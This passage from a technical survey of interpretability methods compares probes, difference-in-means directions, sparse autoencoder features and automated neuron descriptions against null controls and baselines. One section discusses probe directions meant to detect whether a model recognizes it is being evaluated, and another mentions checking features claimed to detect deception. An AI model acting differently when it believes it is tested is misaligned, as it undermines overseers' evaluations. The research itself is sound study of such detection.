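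A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe's extra 0.1 points of accuracy on real parts of speech could easily come from memorization. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, then the most popular way of regularizing probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

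Later work disputed what selectivity measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task does not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model simply memorizes each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on the random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. It had the lowest selectivity of any probe in the study, although another test had ranked it best. Activations encode the word's identity, which makes random tags easier to memorize, so control accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing probes trained on the same activations.

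Even a selective probe does not show that the model uses the concept. In the baseball example, later layers might respond only to formality, and the probe would still separate the texts perfectly. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes on a network with ELMo's word embeddings but untrained layers above them. Those layers had never learned to use parts of speech, yet a linear part-of-speech probe scored 96.3% there, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's second trained layer. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) similarly caution that an SAE feature can be a useful predictor without being a variable the model uses.

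Difference-in-means directions need null controls too, even though they have no trained parameters. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines directions meant to capture whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers build these directions by contrasting prompts that announce an evaluation with prompts that resemble ordinary use. The usual score is the largest absolute difference between the AUC and 0.5 across layers. With dozens of layers to choose from, even a meaningless direction scores well above zero.

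Noël compared scores that Archit Manek had published for four Qwen2.5 models with scores from directions rebuilt using scrambled labels, randomly flipping the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. The scrambled directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. Manek's code included two prompt formats, and no model's original direction beat its scrambled control by two standard deviations under both formats.

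A classifier that only counted words also separated the test set, with an AUC of 0.993, mostly because the evaluation examples were multiple-choice questions and the others were real user requests. Noël notes that comparing it with the directions is unfair, since the word counter was trained on the test set's own labels and the directions were not. But a direction that tracked only the prompt's format would still have scored well on this test set.

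The wording of the contrasting prompts mattered even more. Noël wrapped identical task text in 36 combinations of evaluation and deployment wording. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but with different wordings the similarity fell to 0.37. Depending on the wording, the correlation between a model's size and its score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. A pipeline may beat a single difference-in-means direction only because of the prompt wording used to build that direction, so a fair test needs several wordings. Noël estimates that ranking models reliably takes about nine.

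### SAE features as inputs to a probe

If each SAE feature stands for one concept, a probe on features should have less to learn than a probe on raw activations, which should help most when the data are poor. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, with tasks such as recognizing front-page headlines, logical entailment and ungrammatical sentences. They used Gemma-2-9B for most experiments and repeated the main ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

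The SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average values at the last token differed most between the two classes. The baselines used the raw activation at that token and included logistic regression, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

The researchers tested whether a practitioner who picks the method with the best validation score on each dataset would get better test scores if SAE probes were among the options. Simply comparing the best of many SAE probes with one baseline would have favored the SAEs, because some probe usually does well by luck. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner would have picked SAE probes for 14 of the 113 datasets and done slightly worse on average than without them.

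Four harder settings gave SAEs a better chance:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement at any size.
- **Class imbalance:** between 5% and 95% positive examples. Again there was no meaningful improvement.
- **Label noise:** up to half of the training labels flipped. Validation scores are unreliable here, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average.
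- **Covariate shift:** eight datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language. Logistic regression usually generalized better.

In one of the covariate-shift datasets, an SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations its AUC fell to 0.64, because the feature represented the English words rather than the idea and did not respond to the French phrase at all.

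These results conflicted with an earlier report by Bricken and colleagues, in which SAE probes did slightly better than ordinary ones. That study used every token rather than only the last, and took each feature's maximum over the tokens. This suits SAE features, which are zero at most tokens and become active when their concept appears. The baseline took the maximum of each raw dimension in the same way, which works poorly because a raw dimension mixes many concepts and its largest value may be unrelated to the concept being probed.

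Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced the apparent advantage and then gave the baseline a better way to combine tokens. Their attention-pooled probe has two learned vectors. One, q, decides how much weight each token gets, and the other, v, scores the token:

score = Σₜ aₜ (hₜ·v), where aₜ = exp(hₜ·q) / Σₛ exp(hₛ·q).

| SAE probe | Baseline on raw activations | Datasets where the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
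| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of last token and attention pooling | 8.7% |

More than half of the wins therefore came from comparing against a baseline that couldn't use the other tokens. The remaining 8.7% may include datasets where SAE features are useful, but nobody would know in advance which ones. Gallifant and colleagues, who reported another positive result, also compared pooled SAE features with a baseline that had only the last token. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two studies differ in other ways, so pooling may not explain the whole disagreement.

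### Detecting and steering concepts in AxBench

Probing studies usually pick SAE features with labeled data, while automated pipelines often pick them by their written descriptions, which is harder. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared both approaches with the simple methods, using 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma-2 models. The concepts were machine-written descriptions of SAE features from a public database, so each one came with the feature it was supposed to describe.

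For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that expressed it. The supervised methods trained on 144 examples, half of them positive. The detection test had about 72 more, including difficult negatives that used a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while the method pushed it toward the concept. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was their harmonic mean, so a zero on any one made it zero.

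| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE feature matching the description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |

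The two SAE rows are the most informative for automated interpretability. A feature detected the concept in its own description with an AUC of 0.695. When Wu and colleagues used the training labels to pick the best feature in the dictionary, the AUC rose to 0.917. For most concepts, then, the dictionary contained a good detector, but it wasn't the feature whose automatic description named the concept. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the poor result partly reflects the quality of the descriptions. A pipeline that selects features by such descriptions will have the same problem.

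A detector that used only word counts scored 0.914, and methods that used the activations scored at most 0.03 higher. The texts came from a language model asked to include a concept, and such texts tend to use predictable words.

The linear probe was among the best detectors but among the worst at steering. The baseball example suggests this is because the direction that best separates two groups of texts also corrects for everything else that varies between them. An SAE uses separate directions to detect a feature and to write it back into the activation. Even so, using the labels to find a better detector did not improve steering, which went from 0.165 to 0.157.

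Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, responded that better labels would make SAEs much better at steering. They replaced the machine-written descriptions with users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". For each feature, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active, and matched the feature with the tag that this share predicted best. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with little direct influence on the output, and kept the 50 best matches per forum. On several forums, steering Gemma-2-9B with these features scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench. It still scored below prompting.

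This shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that they beat the simple methods. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the best-matched features, whereas AxBench took a random sample. Prompting also scored higher on their concepts than on the AxBench descriptions, so their concepts were probably easier. The LoRA score came from the original AxBench concepts. They did not report the natural baseline, a difference-in-means direction computed from the same tagged posts.

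Lamsiyah and colleagues report one comparison with that baseline on a different task, making Llama-3.1-8B answer in a chosen language. Difference in means scored 84.5 on raw activations and 42.3 on SAE features. The two versions used different layers, which may account for some of the gap.

### Swapping one variable at a time in MIB

Steering tests whether a direction can push the model toward a concept. The causal-variable track of MIB asks for something more precise: changing one variable inside the model while leaving the others alone. Mueller and colleagues swap the proposed part of an activation between two prompts and check whether the model gives the answer it should give if only that variable had changed. The score is called interchange intervention accuracy:

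IIA = (number of pairs where the edited model gives the predicted answer) / (number of pairs).

The RAVEL task uses facts about cities. Suppose the base prompt is "Paris is on the continent of" and the counterfactual prompt mentions Tokyo. Swapping the continent variable should change the answer to "Asia". If the base prompt asks for the language spoken in Paris instead, the same swap should leave the answer unchanged. Half of the test prompts ask about the swapped variable and half ask about something else. Replacing the whole activation tends to change the answer in both cases, so this method should be right about half the time.

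The strongest baseline method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns new directions instead of choosing among existing ones. It trains a matrix R, whose rows are perpendicular directions of length 1, and swaps only the part of the activation along those directions:

h′ = h_b + RᵀR (h_c − h_b).

In the baseball example, a swap along (1, −1) turns (0, 0) into (0.5, −0.5). The baseball signal becomes 1, as intended, and formality shifts by 0.5 instead of 2. Mueller and colleagues use DAS as a ceiling because only DAS builds its features using information about the variable.

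The other methods learn a mask over existing units, such as raw dimensions, SAE features or principal components (the directions along which activations vary most). All the masks are trained on the same labels, so the comparison isolates the choice of unit. The table gives IIA in percent for Gemma-2, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

| Method | City's continent | City's country | City's language | Position of the right answer | Letter of the right answer |
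|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) | 77 (93) | 95 (97) |
| Mask on raw dimensions | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) | 63 (84) | 84 (99) |
| Mask on SAE features | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) | 51 (65) | 73 (90) |
| Mask on principal components | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) | 52 (81) | 57 (96) |
| Whole activation | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) | 44 (77) | 61 (100) |

The last two columns come from the multiple-choice task. Averaged over layers, SAE features did worse than raw dimensions in every column, by one to four points on the city facts and by 11 or 12 points on the multiple-choice questions. At the best layer for continents, SAE features were one point ahead. The gap between DAS and the raw mask shows that the variables do not align with raw dimensions, but the SAE features did not align with the variables any better.

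A method's score at its best layer can overstate how well it isolates a concept. Replacing the whole activation isolates nothing, yet it scored 100% at one layer for the letter of the right answer. Its average over layers, 61%, shows the weakness.

DAS is also an imperfect upper bound. For the carried digit in two-digit addition, it scored 31% on Gemma-2, which is no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may have no such variable, or may store it in a form that linear directions cannot capture. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes a team that improved DAS's scores on Llama-3.1 by adding nonlinear functions, from 75% to 84% for continents and from 58% to 70% for countries.

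The organizers warn that a sufficiently flexible nonlinear method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. Hewitt and Liang found the same problem with large probes, and it calls for a similar control, such as running the method on a network that cannot do the task. But the simpler of the team's two versions did about as well as the more flexible one, so extra flexibility alone probably does not explain the gain.

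A successful swap is stronger evidence than a successful probe that the model uses a direction, but it can still mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case that Makelov and colleagues found in 2024, in which a direction combined two parts. One part tracked the concept but had no effect on the output, and the other affected the output but was normally inactive. Swapping along the direction carried the signal from the first part to the second and changed the answer through a route the model does not normally use.

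### Concepts that nobody has named

All these comparisons give the simple methods an advantage because someone has already named the concept and labeled examples of it. SAEs and the agents that search their dictionaries are meant for cases where nobody knows what to look for. A probe for baseball, for example, won't show that a model also represents whether it is being tested. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit of supervised methods, and Lamsiyah and colleagues consider open-ended discovery a reasonable use for SAEs even where probes predict better.

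Kantamneni and colleagues made two such discoveries. One of their datasets contained texts by people and by ChatGPT, which an SAE feature that responded mainly to periods and other punctuation separated with an AUC of 0.82. This led them to a flaw in the data: the AI texts more often ended with a period and the human texts with a space. Nobody had thought to label final punctuation. But when they ran the ordinary logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation. They could have found the flaw through this baseline, although they actually found it through the SAE feature.

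The other example favors SAEs more clearly. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one SAE feature repeatedly differed from the labels, and many of the labels turned out to be wrong. Logistic regression also flagged mislabeled sentences. But with correct labels decided by a vote of three language models, the single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the sentences where the original labels were wrong. A probable reason is that logistic regression had learned some of the labeling errors, while a single feature learned without labels was much less able to fit them.

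A probe baseline can therefore test any claim about a concept that already has a name. If a pipeline reports that a feature detects deception, a probe and a difference-in-means direction trained on the same examples show whether the feature detects it unusually well. If the claim is that the feature controls a behavior, the right comparisons are steering with the difference in means and prompting the model. If the claim is that the feature carries a particular variable, a mask on raw dimensions is the baseline and DAS is the ceiling. Each baseline should have access to any labels the pipeline used to choose its feature.

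Probes cannot test how well a pipeline finds concepts that nobody had thought to look for. They can check a discovery afterward, once somebody has labeled examples of it, but the discovery is no less useful if a probe then matches the feature. A fair baseline for discovery must also start without being given the concept. Principal components are one option, and in MIB they scored slightly below SAE features on all three city facts, though the masks that selected the components still needed labels. The punctuation flaw would make a good test case. Each method would be given the texts but not what to look for, and would be scored on whether its output led a person to the flaw.

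## Describing neurons and features with word lists, examples and random controls

SAEs return thousands of features, and neither these features nor a model's neurons come with names. Automated pipelines usually describe such a unit by showing a language model some texts that activate it and asking what they have in common. A list of the words that activate the unit is a much simpler description. Researchers need a way to score both to find out whether the written description adds anything, but the usual scores can be high even for trivial units.

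### The standard loop

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills et al., 2023) introduced the loop by having GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2. OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons and reported that GPT-4's explanations were worse than human-written ones. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) adapted the loop to SAE features in an open-source pipeline.

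Their pipeline runs the model on 10 million tokens of text and records where each feature is active. It then takes 40 excerpts that activate one feature, highlights the active tokens, and asks Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to describe the feature. Finally, a language model judge uses the description to make predictions about other excerpts, and the score measures how good the predictions are.

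| Score | What the judge predicts from the description | Measure | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How strongly the unit activates on each token | Correlation with the real activations | 0 |
| Detection | Whether the unit activates anywhere in a text | Accuracy or AUC | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens in a text are ones that activate the unit | Accuracy or AUC | 0.5 |

Simulation was the original scoring method. Detection and fuzzing, which came later, are cheaper because the judge gives one answer per text instead of one per token. In 2024, EleutherAI, the research group behind the open-source pipeline, estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

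The description depends on which excerpts the language model receives. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the excerpts with the strongest activations leads to specific descriptions that don't fit the feature's weaker activations. Excerpts spread evenly over the range of activation strengths can lead to descriptions too broad to be informative.

### A detection score worked by hand

Suppose a feature is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", an example adapted from Gao and colleagues' 2024 work on scaling up SAEs at OpenAI. The language model describes the feature too broadly, as "the word 'stop'". The judge gets ten sentences and answers yes or no for each. In the last column, a null control, the judge gets a different feature's description.

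| Sentence | Feature active? | "The word 'stop'" | "Names of months" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please don't stop the music. | Yes | Yes | No |
| The rain won't stop until Monday. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Don't stop taking the tablets. | Yes | Yes | No |
| She won't stop asking questions. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trains don't stop here on Sundays. | Yes | Yes | No |
| The bus stop is near the bank. | No | Yes | No |
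| The museum opens at nine. | No | No | No |
| Add two cups of flour. | No | No | No |
| Her novel sold well in Spain. | No | No | No |
| Wages rose in March. | No | No | Yes |

The description gets nine of the ten sentences right, so its accuracy is 0.9. There are 25 ways to pair an activating sentence with a non-activating one. The judge ranks 20 of these pairs correctly, and the five pairs that include the bus stop sentence are ties, which count half, so the AUC is also (20 + 2.5) / 25 = 0.9.

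The judge gets four right with the shuffled description. Over many features, shuffled descriptions should average about 0.5. A higher average would mean the judge can tell the two groups of texts apart without knowing what the feature responds to, perhaps because the activating texts are all computer code.

A score of 0.9 is too high for a description that misses half of what the feature does. The score would usually be even higher, because pipelines pick the non-activating texts at random and few random texts contain "stop". If all five non-activating sentences had contained the word, the judge would have answered yes every time and scored 0.5.

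EleutherAI made the test harder by taking the non-activating texts from those that activate the ten most similar features. Accuracy fell from above 80% to roughly chance. Part of the drop came from a flaw in the test, since similar features are often active on the same texts and the researchers hadn't removed the overlaps. But a description that doesn't distinguish a feature from similar ones is too vague to identify it.

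Fuzzing is no stricter here, because the judge would see some sentences with "stop" marked and others with a different word marked, such as "music", and could sort them perfectly using the broad description. Paulo and colleagues note that descriptions that identify the right tokens but not the right contexts can do well on fuzzing and less well on detection, and they suggest using both.

Simulation penalizes the bus stop more heavily. That sentence and "Please don't stop the music" have 12 words in total. The real activation is 8 on the "stop" in the music sentence and 0 on every other word, while the judge predicts 10 on both uses of "stop". The correlation for these two sentences alone is 0.67, and it would be 1 without the bus stop sentence.

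### Word lists, word patterns and bare examples

The simplest alternative to a written description is a lookup table of each token's average activation, which Bills et al. used as a baseline. To predict activations on a new text, a program looks up each token and ignores the context. In the example, the table would have a high value for "stop" and would lead to the same mistake as the written description, but it requires no language model calls.

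Bills et al. also tried a mixed version in which GPT-4 saw and described only the table's top entries. Atkinson and Feucht note that scores were generally quite low, and lower for neurons in later layers. Scores were higher when the test texts included the ones with the strongest activations, which are also the texts that GPT-4's descriptions are meant to fit.

Word patterns add some context to the description. Neuron to Graph, which Foote and colleagues published in 2023, takes a text that strongly activates a unit and removes the tokens that don't affect the activation. It then tries substitutes for the remaining tokens and stores the combinations that still activate the unit. For the example feature, it should return "don't stop" and "won't stop", which would classify all ten sentences correctly and beat the language model's description. Gao and colleagues used a version of this method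 in 2024 and found that SAEs with more features in total and fewer active at once were the easiest to describe with such patterns.

Patterns work badly when many different phrases can activate a unit. Heap and colleagues give an example from layer 8 of a trained Pythia model, a feature that responds to words about economic development and business, according to its Llama-generated description. A list of patterns for it would be long and still miss new phrasings. A written description should be most useful for features like this.

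Another baseline gives the judge the unit's top examples instead of a description. If the judge predicts equally well from the examples, the description is a convenient summary for people but adds no information about the unit. Evaluations of SAE descriptions usually omit this comparison, although it requires only a change to the judge's prompt.

Recent work covers word lists more than bare examples. In AxBench, a method based on word counts nearly matched the best detectors, but it was trained on labeled texts. Its result therefore shows how much of such a test can be solved using words alone, not how well a word list describes a given feature.

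EleutherAI tested GPT-2's SAE features more directly. The researchers picked out features whose activation came mostly from 20 or fewer distinct tokens, then put each of those tokens into a string of 19 random ones. If the feature still activates, it doesn't depend on context and a word list describes it fully. A substantial share of features in the early layers passed this test.

### Features of networks that have learned nothing

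In their null control with random networks, Heap and colleagues covered five Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on four versions of each:

- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Step 0:** the model as it was before any training.
- **Randomized with embeddings:** random numbers replace all the weights, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix.
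- **Randomized without embeddings:** the same, except that the model keeps its trained token embeddings and output matrix.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and judged them by fuzzing. All three random versions scored about as well as the trained model in many settings, and only the control with noise in place of token embeddings scored near chance.

The noise control suggests why the random networks did so well. In a random network, each token still starts with the same embedding every time it appears. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z contains mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

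Wx = (WD)z.

The random layer changes the directions, but the same few entries of z are active on the same texts, so an SAE can recover them just as well after the layer as before it. Real layers also have nonlinear steps, and in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found that random layers with such steps may even make their inputs look sparser. Fresh noise removes the pattern because a word no longer has the same input each time it appears.

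To measure how far a feature responds to single tokens, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of its activation across tokens:

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in its top examples. A feature that is active only on "Fest" has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. (The base of the logarithm only changes the units.) In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as features came to depend less on single words. In the random models, it stayed low throughout.

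In the random networks, features with higher entropy tended to have worse scores, but the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model had some features with high entropy and high scores. These features responded to many different tokens, and Llama could still describe them. They are the best evidence in the experiment that the SAE captured something the model learned, and averaging over all features obscures them.

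For the simplest features, the written descriptions sometimes missed a pattern that a word list would have found. In the top examples for one feature of a random network, the only active token was "lat", in a web address for the *Los Angeles Times*, in "superlativeness" and in the surname "Dovlatov". Llama described the feature as "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts", among other things. Another feature activated on "Stark", as in Starkville and Tony Stark, but Llama described it as being about people who own or have authority over something.

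Descriptions of a bad SAE's features can also score highly. On the one-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained an SAE with a very small dictionary and only four features active at a time. It was clearly worse than the standard SAE at reconstructing activations, but its descriptions scored about as well.

Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear gap between trained and random one-layer models.

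Conversely, a feature can matter and still score badly. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, because the texts that activate it have no simple property in common. To catch such features, they added an intervention-based score, which measures how well the description fits the text the model writes when researchers change the feature's activation.

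### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reversed the experiment. They kept the trained language model, mainly Gemma-2-2B, and held parts of the SAE at random values. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which contains the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. The researchers compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

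- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.
- **Frozen encoder:** the patterns that activate each feature stay random, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

GPT-4o-mini described 200 features from each SAE and judged each description on 100 texts, half of which activated the feature. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a high score doesn't prove that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

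This is weaker evidence against SAEs than it first appears. The judge only has to predict when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder, and the soft-frozen SAE's encoder is fully trained. The SAE's directions aren't very random either. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value r can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is any direction perpendicular to r, so training can still change it considerably. The researchers calculate that the directions are extremely unlikely to reach a similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary true feature, but the directions can reach about 0.6 with almost any feature.

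The frozen encoder is the better null control for descriptions because it makes the activation patterns random. With it, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, so the score does distinguish learned patterns from random ones. But 30% is high for features that nobody trained to respond to anything, and a pipeline that displays only its best descriptions could still show many high-scoring descriptions of such features. Korznikov and colleagues found random-encoder features that seemed to respond to recognizable abstract concepts.

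The restricted SAEs also came close to the fully trained ones on other tests. On a version of the RAVEL task of editing facts about cities, the full SAE scored 0.72, the soft-frozen one 0.73 and the frozen encoder 0.63. Across models and layers, however, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the restricted ones in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. The description scores come from a single run, so the difference between 0.88 and 0.90 has no error estimate.

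Korznikov and colleagues provide stronger evidence in another experiment in the same paper, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. The true directions in real activations are unknown, so a pipeline run on them would have no direct way to detect the missing features.

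### Neurons as the baseline unit

A neuron is the natural baseline for an SAE feature because finding it requires no extra training. Neurons usually get lower automated scores. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) summarizes the earlier pipeline's results as a large advantage for SAE features, even when compared with only the most active neurons in each layer.

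*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports more recent scores for neurons. GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons in each of several models, then classified 20 new texts per neuron as activating it or not.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.565 |
| Wider ordinary transformer, about as capable as the sparse one | 0.605 |
| Ordinary transformer as wide as the sparse one | 0.667 |
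| Transformer trained to use only a few neurons at a time | 0.866 |

Neurons in the ordinary transformer scored barely above chance. Most of the improvement came from sparsity, which SAEs also impose. Together with the random-network results, this suggests that units get higher automated scores when they are active rarely and on similar texts, whether or not the model does anything important with those units. SAE features therefore score higher partly because of how researchers built the SAE.

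The early descriptions of neurons also did badly on stricter tests. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons in GPT-2 XL activate on all the texts that refer to the concept named in GPT-4's description, and on no others. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and interventions on the neurons gave little evidence that the neurons had the causal role described.

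Two publications from late 2026 argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

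Both findings are compatible with low automated scores. If a neuron does one thing when positive and another when negative, a single description will get half of its behavior wrong. If it has several meanings that rarely occur together, its top examples will look like a mixture, even though its meaning in any particular text may be clear. A fairer neuron baseline would describe and score each sign separately.

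Another advantage of neurons is that they stay the same each time someone analyzes the model, while SAE features depend on the random initialization of the SAE. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2 from different initializations and ranked the features by how much damage removing each one did. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in a second SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

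The researchers traced the problem to a single direction that accounts for most of the variance in GPT-2's activations. Each SAE rebuilt this direction from a different set of features, and those features dominated the ranking. When the researchers removed the direction before training and added it back afterward, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. The two Gemma-2 models they tested didn't have the problem. A pipeline that focuses on describing the most important features should check for this problem, or it may describe features that are specific to one training run.

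SAEs can separate concepts that share neurons, and their features are much easier to describe than neurons are. Neurons, however, are the model's own parts, so using them doesn't require a second network. Of these differences, automated scores can measure only how easy neurons and features are to describe, and SAE features score higher.

### How much the score depends on the pipeline

Comparing scores from different papers is risky, because the scores also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the unit. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

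- **Text collection:** general web text from two sources, Wikipedia or computer code.
- **Draw:** five random selections of 10 excerpts from the 100 that most activated the feature.
- **Describing model:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- **Wording:** the original description or one of three paraphrases.
- **SAE type:** three designs, as a measure of the differences that researchers usually want to detect.

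The table shows the percentage of the variance that the researchers attributed to each choice.

| Model and score | Text collection | Draw | Describing model | Wording | SAE type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia, detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus, detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
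| Apertus, fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |

The type of SAE never accounted for more than 15%. The model that wrote the description mattered less than the texts the researchers used. Some of the effect of the text collection may be real, since a feature for Python code will look different on Wikipedia. But scores also disagreed between the two collections of general web text, where this explanation is weak. Fuzzing scores were sensitive even to paraphrasing, which shouldn't change them if the judge responds to the meaning.

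Simulation scores can depend little on the description. For one Pythia feature, five draws led to nearly identical descriptions, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time.

The averages for simulation changed almost as much, from −0.12 on one draw to 0.52 on another. With about 240 features, chance differences in each feature's excerpts should shift the average by only a few hundredths. A shift of 0.64 suggests that something affected all the features in a draw together, such as a shared set of test texts or a fault in the scoring. The judge is also prompted to give one number per text rather than one per token, so each correlation may be computed from very few numbers. The original version of the simulation score may not be as unstable as the one in this study.

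Detection scores were more stable. Their average on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws, so comparing two methods by their average detection scores is reasonable. Using the scores to pick out individual features is much less reliable, because the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as random selections would.

The choice of unit can still matter despite the small share for SAE type, because the three designs were similar and bigger changes produce bigger differences. Paulo and colleagues compared SAEs with transcoders, training both on the MLP layers of Pythia-160M. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output from itself. With the same describing model, judge and procedure, a version of the transcoder scored 80.9% on detection and the SAE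 70.2%. That gap is several times the spread between draws that van der Ben and colleagues found for average detection scores.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws before interpreting a difference, and reporting how consistently features keep their scores. The same applies to baselines. Researchers who report 0.85 for their pipeline's descriptions can't use a neuron score of 0.57 from another paper as a baseline, because the texts, the describing model and the judge were different. They have to score the neurons, the word lists and the shuffled descriptions themselves, on the same texts and with the same judge. The non-activating texts should include some that contain the words that most strongly activate the unit, since those are the texts on which a description can outperform a word list.

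## One pass by a language model against an agent that runs experiments

In the standard loop for describing neurons and features, a language model sees a fixed set of texts and writes its description once. An interpretability agent can gather more evidence by picking an experiment, reading the result and deciding what to try next, which takes many more calls to the model. Comparing the agent with a one-pass system shows whether those extra calls improve the explanation, and on published circuits they have made little difference.

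### The loop and its one-pass counterpart

Take the feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A one-pass system can't tell from the feature's top texts alone whether it responds to every "stop". An agent can run the model on "The bus stop is near the bank" and see that the feature stays inactive.

Haklay and colleagues built an agent that studies one attention head or MLP layer at a time. It starts with 20 prompts from the task, along with attention patterns and logit lens readings for ten of them. In each round, it analyzes the latest results, lists several hypotheses and requests experiments that could distinguish between them. It can look at attention patterns, apply the logit lens and patch activations, including on prompts it writes itself. When it stops requesting experiments, it writes a short description of the component. Claude Opus 4.1, the 2025 model behind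 the agent, then groups components that share a function, using only the descriptions and the evidence for them.

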